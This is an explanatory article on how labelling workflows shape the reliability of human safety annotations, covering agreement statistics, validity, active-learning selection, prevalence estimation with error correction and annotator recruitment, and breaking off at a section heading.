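# How labelling workflows determine the reliability of human annotations for AI safety data

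## Safety labels, the labelling pipeline and measures of reliability

A safety label records a judgement that a piece of content, such as a post, an image or a chatbot conversation, is harmful or acceptable. It often includes a category (such as harassment or self-harm) or a severity. People called annotators read or view the content and assign labels under written instructions. Classifiers, training sets and tests for AI safety all depend on these labels, so how a team chooses the content, instructs the annotators and settles disagreements affects their quality.

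Moderation is the most familiar use of safety labels. A company collects labelled examples and uses them to train a safety classifier, a model that detects harmful content. In 2022, OpenAI described a moderation system built this way, which scores text for categories including hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

Developers also use people's judgements to make a language model itself less harmful. In work Anthropic published in 2022, crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) tried to draw harmful replies out of a model and compared pairs of its replies. Anthropic trained a second model to predict their choices, then used that model's scores as the reward in training the assistant.

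Benchmarks, the fixed tests on which researchers compare models, need labels too. *IndicSafe* (2026) measures the safety of language models in South Asian languages, using GPT-4o to judge their responses. To check GPT-4o's judgements, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000 responses, 5% of the total, as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A senior reviewer decided the final labels.

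The harm a wrong label does depends on how the label is used. A moderation classifier trained on it repeats the mistake on similar messages. A model in training may learn from it to refuse something harmless. In a benchmark, it counts against the better answer, and readers can't detect the error from the scores alone.

### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "If he parks in my spot again I'm torching that truck." The message must be selected before anyone can judge it. Harmful content is rare in production traffic (the content that a deployed service receives or generates), so teams often use a model's scores to choose what people review. This message enters the batch because an existing classifier gave it a middling score for violence.

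The team then has to decide how much the annotator will see. The message reads like a threat on its own, but it reads differently after ten earlier messages in which the user jokes about a brother's parking. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers about their labelling projects, and six had struggled with this choice of unit. One had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. That team chose longer passages because annotators agreed more often about them, but a remark that came up three times in one exchange then counted only once.

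The instructions define a violent threat and give examples. Three of the annotators the team has selected and trained then read the message. Two mark it harmful and one marks it acceptable.

The team now checks the quality of the whole batch. It can measure how often annotators agree, or compare their answers with gold labels, which the team treats as correct, usually because an expert set them. If the quality is too low, the team has to find out why and make changes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) collects recommended practices for this work. Its main advice is to label in small batches and evaluate each one before starting the next, so that the instructions change at known points and early and late labels stay consistent.

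Once the batch passes, adjudication settles a final label for each item. A majority vote would label the message harmful. A senior reviewer might overrule the majority, reasoning that the policy covers threats against people and a truck is property. An auditor later relabels a sample of the annotators' work, which may not include the message. Usually only the final label enters the dataset. Klie and colleagues suggest publishing the individual annotators' labels alongside it. Without them, a classifier is trained on the message exactly as if every annotator had agreed.

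### Scoring a classifier, and scoring the annotators

Teams judge a safety classifier by comparing its output with gold labels. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful according to the gold labels. If a classifier flags 25 messages, including 15 of those 20, its precision is 15/25 = 0.60 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75.

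F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.02 and an F1 of about 0.04.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which content counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages and usually raises more false alarms. The area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every threshold (AUPRC) summarises the classifier's performance without choosing one threshold. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while one that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, the share of content that is harmful, which is 0.02 in this example. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore much more impressive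 on a dataset with 2% harmful content than on one with 40%.

All of these numbers depend on the gold labels being correct. Suppose that five of the ten apparent false alarms were harmful messages that the annotators had missed. Then there were actually 25 harmful messages and the classifier caught 20 of them, so its precision and recall are both 0.80, even though the classifier itself has not changed.

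No team has gold labels for every item, or it wouldn't need annotators. Teams usually measure inter-annotator agreement instead, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage is very misleading when harmful content is rare. If two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 messages as harmful, and 10 of those are the same messages, they agree on 98% of all messages but on only half of the messages each of them marked as harmful.

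| | B: harmful | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: acceptable | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 messages, or 98%. Yet an annotator who clicked "acceptable" a thousand times without reading would also agree with either of them on 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

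κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98. The chance agreement pₑ is the probability that the annotators would agree if each kept their own rate of "harmful" labels but assigned them to messages at random. Both would choose "harmful" with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and "acceptable" with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so pₑ = 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608. This gives κ = 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. The annotator who never reads the messages gets a kappa of 0. The lower figure fits the table better, because the annotators agreed on only 10 of the 30 messages that at least one of them marked as harmful.

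Kappa can also mislead, because it changes with prevalence. If the two annotators had each marked 500 messages as harmful and still disagreed on 20, raw agreement would again be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96. A team that measures kappa on a batch with a lot of harmful content cannot assume the same figure for live traffic.

No kappa value is generally accepted as good enough. On a widely used scale from 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but Klie and colleagues point out that these bands are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation. Cohen's kappa also handles only two annotators at a time. For more, researchers use Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, and alpha can also handle missing labels and ordered scales such as severity. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), in which people rated how harmful models' replies were, reports exact agreement,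 alpha, and Gwet's AC2, which is suited to skewed data. Researchers have not settled on one measure, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) offers a guide to choosing among them.

The meaning of an agreement score also depends on whose labels are compared. *IndicSafe* reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators, which rises to 0.67 with partial credit for near misses such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe". The annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's own prompt, so the kappa measures how similarly they and GPT-4o applied the same instructions, not whether those instructions describe unsafe output well.

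### Agreement on the wrong thing

Reliability is distinct from validity. A label is reliable if another annotator, or the same one on another day, would make the same judgement. It is valid if it captures the concept the team meant to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not establish it, because annotators can all misread a concept in the same way. Harvey and colleagues object to the common habit of treating agreement as evidence of both.

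Safety benchmark labels could have a kappa near 1 and still measure safety poorly. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several benchmarks, including AIR-Bench, AILuminate and SorryBench, treat refusal as the only desired response. Annotators can easily agree on whether a model refused. But if a model answers a worrying question about medication with accurate and protective advice, such a benchmark counts the answer as a failure.

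*Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) reviews a 2019 experiment in which models predicted higher toxicity for statements in African American English than for others. When the researchers told annotators to consider the dialect and the speaker's likely race, the annotators marked fewer of the statements as toxic. Some of the original labels evidently reflected annotators' reactions to the dialect. Adding more annotators who reacted the same way would have raised agreement without correcting those labels.

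No single number measures validity, but Harvey and colleagues take several ways of checking for problems from measurement theory in the social sciences. Content validity means that the definition covers the whole concept, which a team can examine before anyone labels anything. Face validity means that the finished labels look right to someone who reads a sample of them. Discriminant validity means that the labels do not track something they should not, such as dialect. A team can test this by training a model on the labels to predict the unwanted property. If the model does well, the labels have a problem. Predictive validity means that the labels support a good model, and machine learning teams check this almost by default. This check is weak for safety labels if the same annotators labelled the model's test set, because both sets of labels will then contain the same misreading.

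### Five sources of bad labels

The vote on the message about the truck was two to one. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems that could have caused this split: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. The distinction is useful in practice because a remedy for one does little for another.

An error occurs when an annotator does not follow the instructions. For example, one of the three annotators may have seen the word "torching" and pressed "violence" without reading further. The researchers interviewed mostly described errors as honest mistakes caused by tiredness or labelling by keyword. Feedback and retraining help, as does removing the annotator if the mistakes persist.

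Ambiguity arises when the instructions lack the information needed to decide a case. For example, if they define a threat as a statement of intent to do violence but never mention property, three careful annotators will each decide in their own way whether threats to property count. Retraining them won't help because there is no rule to teach. The instructions need a new rule or category.

Annotators may disagree because the content lacks the information they need, though this can look the same as disagreement caused by unclear rules. If the team cut a message out of its conversation, for example, no rule will help annotators determine whether the user was joking. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) introduces a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images. Its annotators, all with backgrounds in AI safety, reached an average kappa of 0.85 on contextual safety and 0.74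 on intrinsic safety. Within intrinsic safety, kappa was only 0.63 for malicious image editing, because the harmful intent behind a subtle edit is sometimes hard to infer from the edited picture alone. The team can show annotators more, such as the original picture and the user's request, or drop the item. However, dropping unclear items removes cases that a deployed classifier will still have to decide.

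Subjectivity arises when annotators read the same rule and the same message but disagree about what is acceptable because their values or beliefs differ. In a 2022 study that Beck reviews, conservative annotators marked African American English as toxic more often than others did, and racist language less often. Harvey and colleagues list the same remedies for subjectivity as for ambiguity, better instructions and a refined set of labels, which somewhat blurs their distinction between the two. Adding a missing detail to the instructions can resolve ambiguity, but clearer wording alone will not resolve a conflict of values, so the team has to decide whose view counts. It can impose one rule on everybody (prescriptive annotation) or ask annotators for their own view and keep the differences (descriptive annotation).

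Identity is the odd one out, because the fault lies in who gave the label and not in what the label is. The example in Harvey and colleagues is an AI system that answers a task meant to elicit human preferences. Even a plausible answer is then the wrong kind of evidence. A related case in safety data concerns a set of English-language tweets that annotators labelled for hate speech: Beck notes that 48% of those annotators lived in Venezuela. Beck is careful to add that English as a second language does not mean poor English. Still, in an earlier experiment by Beck and co-authors, in which all the annotators lived in the United States, non-native speakers marked significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. If a team wants to know how fluent readers take slang and sarcasm, it has to recruit other people, and no amount of feedback will substitute for that. (One could also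 file the Venezuelan case under error, if the annotators simply misread some tweets. The boundaries are not sharp.)

Misdiagnosing disagreement harms annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of annotation managers who treated every low-agreement label as an error, rejected many annotators' work and refused to pay for it. Where the instructions had caused the disagreement, the next group of annotators would have disagreed in the same way.

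To tell the sources apart, Harvey and colleagues suggest giving annotators a button for "this cannot be labelled", which helps to separate impossibility from ambiguity. They also suggest asking the same annotator again later to separate ambiguity from subjectivity.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of one annotator's labels for the same items at different times. It can help distinguish settled opinions from guesses about what the instructions meant. Someone with a settled opinion about threats against trucks, for example, should give the same answer two weeks later, while someone who was guessing may well not. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) presents this reasoning as a grid.

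| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each repeats their own labels | Subjective item | Straightforward item |
| Each changes their own labels | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic error, or a shift in values |

They then had crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four datasets, one of them on offensive language, and relabel them two weeks later. Sixteen people completed both rounds. On offensive language, they repeated their own label 74.4% of the time, while any two of them agreed 68.3% of the time. With only two possible labels, a person answering at random would repeat about half of their labels. The researchers had deliberately picked items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary content should produce more consistent labels. But an earlier study of hate speech, which Abercrombie et al. (2023)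 reported in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found almost the same figure, 74.5%.

The grid did not work as a diagnosis. Two researchers read the items and classed each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classes showed no significant relation to the items' positions on the grid (p = 0.26). The researchers also agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 on offensive language and 0.02 on one of the other tasks. The experiment was small and these classes were unreliable, so it was a weak test. It gives little support to the advice to separate ambiguity from subjectivity by retesting. An annotator may also change an answer because they are tired or have come to understand the task better.

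Retesting can still show how much of the disagreement between annotators would also appear if one person rated the same items twice. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* attributes the uneven harm ratings for some models' replies to inherent ambiguity rather than random noise or annotator error. Agreement between annotators is not enough to confirm this, but repeat ratings from the same people would at least help estimate the amount of noise.

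Very few researchers collect repeat labels from the same annotators. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of language technology papers, which held more than 80,000, and found 56 that report test-retest agreement. More than half of those concerned machine translation, and one dealt with abusive language.

### What labelling teams report doing

Klie and colleagues' 2024 survey provides the broadest evidence on ordinary practice. They used an index called Papers With Code to collect 591 papers that introduced text datasets at leading conferences and journals in the field, and recorded which quality measures each paper described. Of these papers, 314 mentioned human annotation or validation. The evidence stops at November 2022, the date of the index snapshot they used.

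They graded quality management as excellent in about 25% of the papers, adequate in about 45% and subpar in the remaining 30%. A subpar paper reported no agreement figure, validation, manual inspection or error rate, and at most pooled several annotators' answers. Only 22% mentioned a pilot study, and 18% mentioned training the annotators.

Just over half of the papers with human annotators gave an agreement figure, and many of those misused it. In 52% of cases, they did not interpret the figure. Some papers called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Others applied the 1977 scale for Cohen's kappa to Fleiss's kappa, or reported Cohen's kappa where more than two people had labelled each item. About one in nine relied only on raw percentage agreement, on which an annotator who never reads the messages would score 98% in the worked example. Of 91 agreement figures calculated from part of a dataset,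 47 used 200 items or fewer, and no paper gave a confidence interval. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 items. Even that may be too few for safety data, because at the worked example's 2% rate, 500 messages would contain about ten harmful ones.

The survey covers popular datasets from selective venues, which probably look better than average. It may also understate quality, since some teams surely did more than they reported. It largely omits industrial datasets, which include most moderation data. One author graded all the papers, with repeated checks, so there is no figure for agreement between graders. The survey records which practices teams used, but not how much those practices improved the labels.

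The interviews by Harvey and colleagues, from November and December 2025, are more recent than the survey and much smaller. All ten participants were researchers in North America who worked in law, education or general machine learning, and none worked in content safety. The interviews cannot show how common any practice is, but they help explain the pattern in the survey. Seven of the ten participants computed agreement. Several of them doubted that high agreement meant correct labels but pursued it anyway, because outsiders would not otherwise accept the data as valid. Eight checked a sample of labels by eye but generally did not publish these checks. One participant said of annotators relabelling their own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Three believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for each, because the next step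 of the project required one.

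## Selecting content from live traffic for labelling

A classifier had selected the message about the truck for labelling. A team that chose messages at random would rarely see one like it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation system. In the paper's sample of user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At those rates, a random batch of 2,000 prompts contains on average less than one example of each. Annotators would have to read nearly 600,000 prompts to find 100 hateful threats.

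Rarity is still a problem. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), at Google, study advertisements that become offensive only when they appear next to a particular search query. They list severe data scarcity and the high cost of human labelling among their main obstacles.

The usual remedy, selection by a model's scores, is called active learning.

### OpenAI's procedure in 2022

Markov and colleagues selected messages in repeated rounds, each time using the latest version of their classifier. (Public and synthetic examples supplied the training data for the earliest version.)

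Each round began with a large random sample of production traffic. After any personal data in the sample was masked, the classifier scored every message for each category of harm.

From this pool they made three selections in parallel. One was random, so that part of the training data would still resemble ordinary traffic. Another came from messages that scored above a threshold in some category and so probably broke the rules. The last consisted of messages with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This is called uncertainty sampling, and it is how the truck message would have been selected. Labelling such a message usually changes the classifier more than labelling one that already scores 0.99.

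Finally, they merged the three selections and reweighted them using metadata, giving each group of messages a weight proportional to the square root of its size. They do not say which metadata they used, but suppose it was the app each message came from. If one app supplied 10,000 candidates and another 100, a proportional draw would take 100 messages from the large app for every one from the small app. The square roots are 100 and 10, so the ratio falls to ten to one, which gives the small app a larger share of the sample without crowding out the other messages.

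The team also changed the mix of the three selections over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

### The comparison with random sampling

To test the procedure, Markov and colleagues trained classifiers starting from the same 6,000 labelled public examples, once with active learning and once with random sampling. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production messages, chose about 2,000 for labelling and added them to the training set. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random.

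| Category | Random | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

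The gain is large in every row, but the ratios for the rarest categories are imprecise. If the percentages cover all three rounds, 0.03% of 6,000 random messages is about two. One more would have lowered the ratio from 22 to about 13, and one fewer would have raised it to about 40.

The classifiers trained on actively selected messages also improved more in every category, measured by AUPRC on about 5,500 production messages. The improvement was up to tenfold for rare categories. This result may also rest on few examples, because only about five of the messages concerned self-harm if they were drawn at random.

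The experiment compared the whole mixture with random sampling, so it does not show how much the high-scoring and uncertain selections each contributed. Markov and colleagues call their strategy "quite simple". Limited computing power kept them from trying diversity sampling, which picks items that differ from one another, for example by grouping similar messages and drawing from each group.

Later pipelines use grouping to find the hard cases. In a method that Google published in 2025, a language model first labels a large pool. Clustering then finds places where items labelled harmful and acceptable overlap, and experts label only those. The team retrains the model and repeats the process, using Cohen's kappa to track how well the model agrees with the experts. According to joejoe1313's summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), this cut the training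 data needed by up to 10,000 times with no loss of performance. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar approach to selecting items for gold sets, using propensity scores (estimates of how likely an item is to belong to a given group) to widen the range of content that experts label.

### How selection changes the reliability of a label

Selection affects how many labels are correct even if the annotators work as before. Suppose they mark 90% of harmful messages as harmful (their recall) and wrongly mark 1% of acceptable messages as harmful (their false-positive rate). The table applies these rates to 100,000 messages at each of the two self-harm rates from OpenAI's experiment.

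| | Random (0.09% self-harm) | Active learning (1.85% self-harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm messages | 90 | 1,850 |
| Self-harm messages labelled as self-harm | 81 | 1,665 |
| Other messages labelled as self-harm | 999 | 982 |
| Share of self-harm labels that are correct | 7.5% | 63% |

In the random sample, more than nine in ten self-harm labels are wrong. Nearly all the messages are acceptable, so a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. In general:

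precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The "acceptable" labels get slightly worse. Annotators miss 9 self-harm messages in the random sample and 185 in the selected one, so the share of "acceptable" labels that are wrong rises from about 0.01% to 0.2%. The improvement in the other labels outweighs this small increase in errors.

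However, the calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes at the same rate on both samples, and they probably don't. Most random messages are obviously harmless, whereas active learning picks messages near the boundary. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model does most of the labelling. When experts recheck the model's false positives, they typically find borderline content rather than plainly benign content. Human annotators are likely to find the same content difficult.

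If the false-positive rate on the selected messages rose to 3%, only 36% of the self-harm labels would be correct. The rate would have to reach about 21% before those labels were as unreliable as those from the random sample. So selection helps even under quite pessimistic assumptions, but a team that measured its annotators' error rates on ordinary traffic would overestimate the benefit. Recall may also fall on harder messages.

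### Harms that never reach the annotators

Selecting messages by a classifier's scores can only find harms that the classifier at least partly recognises. If it scores a harmful message near zero, the message will not be selected as either high-scoring or uncertain, so annotators never label it and the next classifier cannot learn from it. Markov and colleagues found that their model handled typos and deliberately altered spellings poorly, so repeated rounds of selection could have missed harmful messages written that way.

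Some harms score low because the classifier's input leaves out context. The advertisements that Kumar and colleagues study may look innocent without the search query. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signs of risk in ChatGPT conversations can be spread over several messages or hidden in ordinary ones. A system that scores one message at a time would tend to miss these signs at any threshold.

The random part of the batch is a weak safeguard. If 500 of the 2,000 messages in each batch were random, they would include about one self-harm message every two batches, and the classifier might already recognise it. A team can use a larger random share, add diversity sampling, or draw more heavily on user reports and other sources that do not depend on the classifier.

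Measurements of enforcement have a similar gap. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company samples content it has already acted on and has people check whether each item broke the rules. This can reveal wrongful removals but not violations that stayed up.

### Estimating prevalence from a selected sample

The 40% of actively selected messages that were harmful is obviously not the prevalence of harm in OpenAI's traffic. A team can still estimate prevalence from a selected sample if it knows the probability with which it selected each item. It gives each labelled item a weight equal to one divided by that probability:

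estimated prevalence = Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if item i is harmful and 0 if it is acceptable, and πᵢ is its probability of selection.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, and a classifier gives 2,000 of them a high score. The team labels half of the high-scoring messages and one in a hundred of the others.

| | Messages | Labelled | Harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
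| High score | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Low score | 98,000 | 980 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,980 | 201 | | 500 |

The estimate is 500 harmful messages in 100,000, or 0.5%, although 10% of the labelled messages were harmful. One harmful message with a low score accounts for a fifth of the estimate. If the annotators had found no harmful messages among those with low scores, the estimate would have been 0.4%, and if they had found two, it would have been 0.6%.

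Every item needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the traffic. OpenAI's 2022 procedure met this condition by including randomly selected messages. But the square-root weighting changed the mix of those messages too, so anyone using them to estimate prevalence would also have to correct for the weighting.

Dividing traffic into groups by score, as in this example, is a form of stratified sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating the recall of a platform's moderation, which requires estimating how much harmful content the platform missed. A plain random sample large enough for this could burden companies disproportionately. The paper's case study of Reddit found several possible ways to report recall, because the European Union's Act does not specify one.

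### Counting views instead of posts

Social media platforms usually measure prevalence as a share of views. If one post in a thousand is harmful and it receives a tenth of all views, harmful content makes up 0.1% of posts but 10% of views. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post seen once. Facebook's measure includes harm that nobody detected or reported. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar figure for YouTube, the Violative View Rate, for which reviewers judge a sample of video views.

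At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give each item a selection weight of roughly its views that day multiplied by a classifier's risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection, and items without a score typically get the day's median. Views affect both the chance of selection and the quantity being measured, so they cancel out in the estimate. An item with a score of 0.9 therefore counts about a ninth as much as one with a score of 0.1.

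Over a year of daily runs, this produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone, depending on the policy area. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in an area's prevalence from one week to the next.

Favouring high-scoring items more strongly when sampling improves precision only up to a point. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items and drew samples of 10,000 for labelling, raising the score to different powers before using it as a sampling weight. Using the score itself made the 95% confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, and squaring it gave a further improvement of about 15%. With the fourth power, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself. This was because a few low-scoring items had such large weights in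 the estimate that 10,000 labels carried about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones.

They also made the simulated classifier worse at separating harmful from acceptable items. This widened the interval by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. A poor classifier therefore makes this kind of estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, if the labels are correct. The same classifier would do more damage if the team used it to select training data, because weighting cannot make up for examples that nobody labelled.

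Labelling a new sample for every product experiment would still cost too much. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) address this problem at Pinterest by using an unbiased labelled sample to learn how often items with a given score are violations. They then apply those rates to the much larger logs from each experiment.

### Correcting the estimate for annotator error

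Weighting corrects for how the team chose the items, but it can magnify annotators' mistakes. In the example with 100,000 messages, each low-scoring message counted 100 times. Annotators with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly mark about ten of the 980 low-scoring messages as harmful. After weighting, those errors would raise an estimate of 0.5% to about 1.5%.

A team that knows its annotators' error rates can correct for them. Specificity is the share of acceptable items that annotators label as acceptable, or one minus the false-positive rate. The observed rate of harm combines the real cases that annotators catch with their false alarms:

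observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known from medical screening as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If annotators mark 1.5% of traffic as harmful, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the estimated true rate is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56%. Nearly two thirds of the items they marked as harmful would then be false positives.

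This result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. At 98.8% the estimate would be 0.34%, and at 99.2% it would be 0.78%. At 98.4% it would be negative, which would mean the assumed specificity was wrong or the sample was unusual. To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points, a team would need reliable labels for about 9,500 acceptable items.

When harm is rare, recall affects the measured rate much less than false positives do. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if true prevalence is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be 90% too high. Lowering recall to 50% would reduce that overestimate by 40 percentage points, while a higher false-positive rate could increase it almost without limit. They therefore tune the labelling model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

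Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. People check a subsample drawn with the same selection weights as the main sample. Error rates may differ between popular and obscure items or between risky and safe ones, so a convenient set of test items could give the wrong correction. If measured prevalence suddenly rises, the model labels the same items again and experts review the violations that contribute most to the estimate.

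*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a safety limit. Another model judges a large set of responses, and a smaller, human-labelled set provides estimates of the judge's recall and false-positive rate. The test sets a stricter pass mark to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. It can outperform a test that uses the human labels alone, but only if the judge is accurate enough. It performs much worse than it would if the judge's error rates were known exactly, so the judge's labels do not remove the need for a good human sample.

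### Published prevalence figures in 2025 and 2026

Meta's figures show how much a change in labelling can affect measured prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a higher prevalence of nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to better reviewer training and workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The following quarter, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the same explanation and said only that prevalence "appeared to increase". Changes in labelling could therefore have produced an apparent rise of about half, even if what users saw had not changed.

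The H1 2026 report also announced that later figures would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but if the measurement method also changed during this period, the published rates don't show how much of the fall came from each change. Labelling the same sample with both the old and new methods would show how much the change in measurement affected the rate.

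Rule changes have a similar effect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in the Violative View Rate to stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025. Some harms have no comparable figure. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for content that breaks its Community Standards.

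OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT concern even rarer content. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% indicated possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% indicated possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these numbers might change materially as its definitions and methods developed. It also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these conversations do not represent average traffic.

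OpenAI did not publish false-positive rates with its prevalence estimates. If the true rate of messages suggesting psychosis or mania were 0.01%, wrongly flagging 0.01% of ordinary messages would roughly double the measured rate.

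## Recruiting, testing and managing annotators

Correcting a prevalence estimate requires knowing the annotators' recall and specificity, which depend on who the annotators are and how the team treats them. All ten researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had had to choose between experts, crowdworkers, AI or a mixture. They generally saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said that cost or time kept them from using experts regularly.

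### Experts, staff, vendors and crowdworkers

The main groups of human annotators differ roughly as follows.

| | Well suited to | Cost | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | Harms that need specialist knowledge, such as bad medical advice; gold labels | Highest per label | Too few labels; shared professional assumptions |
| Trained in-house staff | Long policies that change often | High, even when there is little to label | A small group that may share the same blind spots |
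| Contracted vendors' staff | Large volumes under a settled policy | Usually lower than in-house | Staff turnover; the client may not know who labelled what |
| Crowdworkers | Short tasks; ordinary readers' reactions | Lowest per label, before discarded work | Careless answers, little training, undisclosed AI use |

Experienced annotators can still disagree. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite an earlier study in which professional moderators labelling comments reached a kappa of only 0.46.

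In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers repeated labelling tasks from published research and agreed with the original human coders consistently less than language models did. For each task, they saw ten texts on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The study did not test safety labelling, and someone who labels 20 texts has little time to learn a codebook. Still, the result weakens the case for hiring crowdworkers simply because they are human. A better reason to hire them is to learn what a broad range of people think.

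A team that hires a vendor gives up much of its control over recruitment. *Quality Assured* (2024) compared four annotation companies with 708 crowdworkers on image labelling. The researchers set entry requirements for the crowdworkers, but the companies assigned their own staff, as they would for an ordinary client. The supply chain can also be hard to trace. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms operating in 43 African countries, mainly for North American and European clients, and argues that outsiders know little about them because the industry is secretive.

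Vendors' staff also change. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news outlet, reports that orders at some local labelling centres came in waves and that people left when work ran out. When orders returned, the centres took on new recruits, quality fell and more work had to be redone. The report does not measure the drop in quality, but a client could check for one by giving the same gold items to old and new staff.

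Some AI companies now recruit academics and professionals at much higher pay. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, disputes an essay's claim that this is ending low-paid data work.

### Screening by past record

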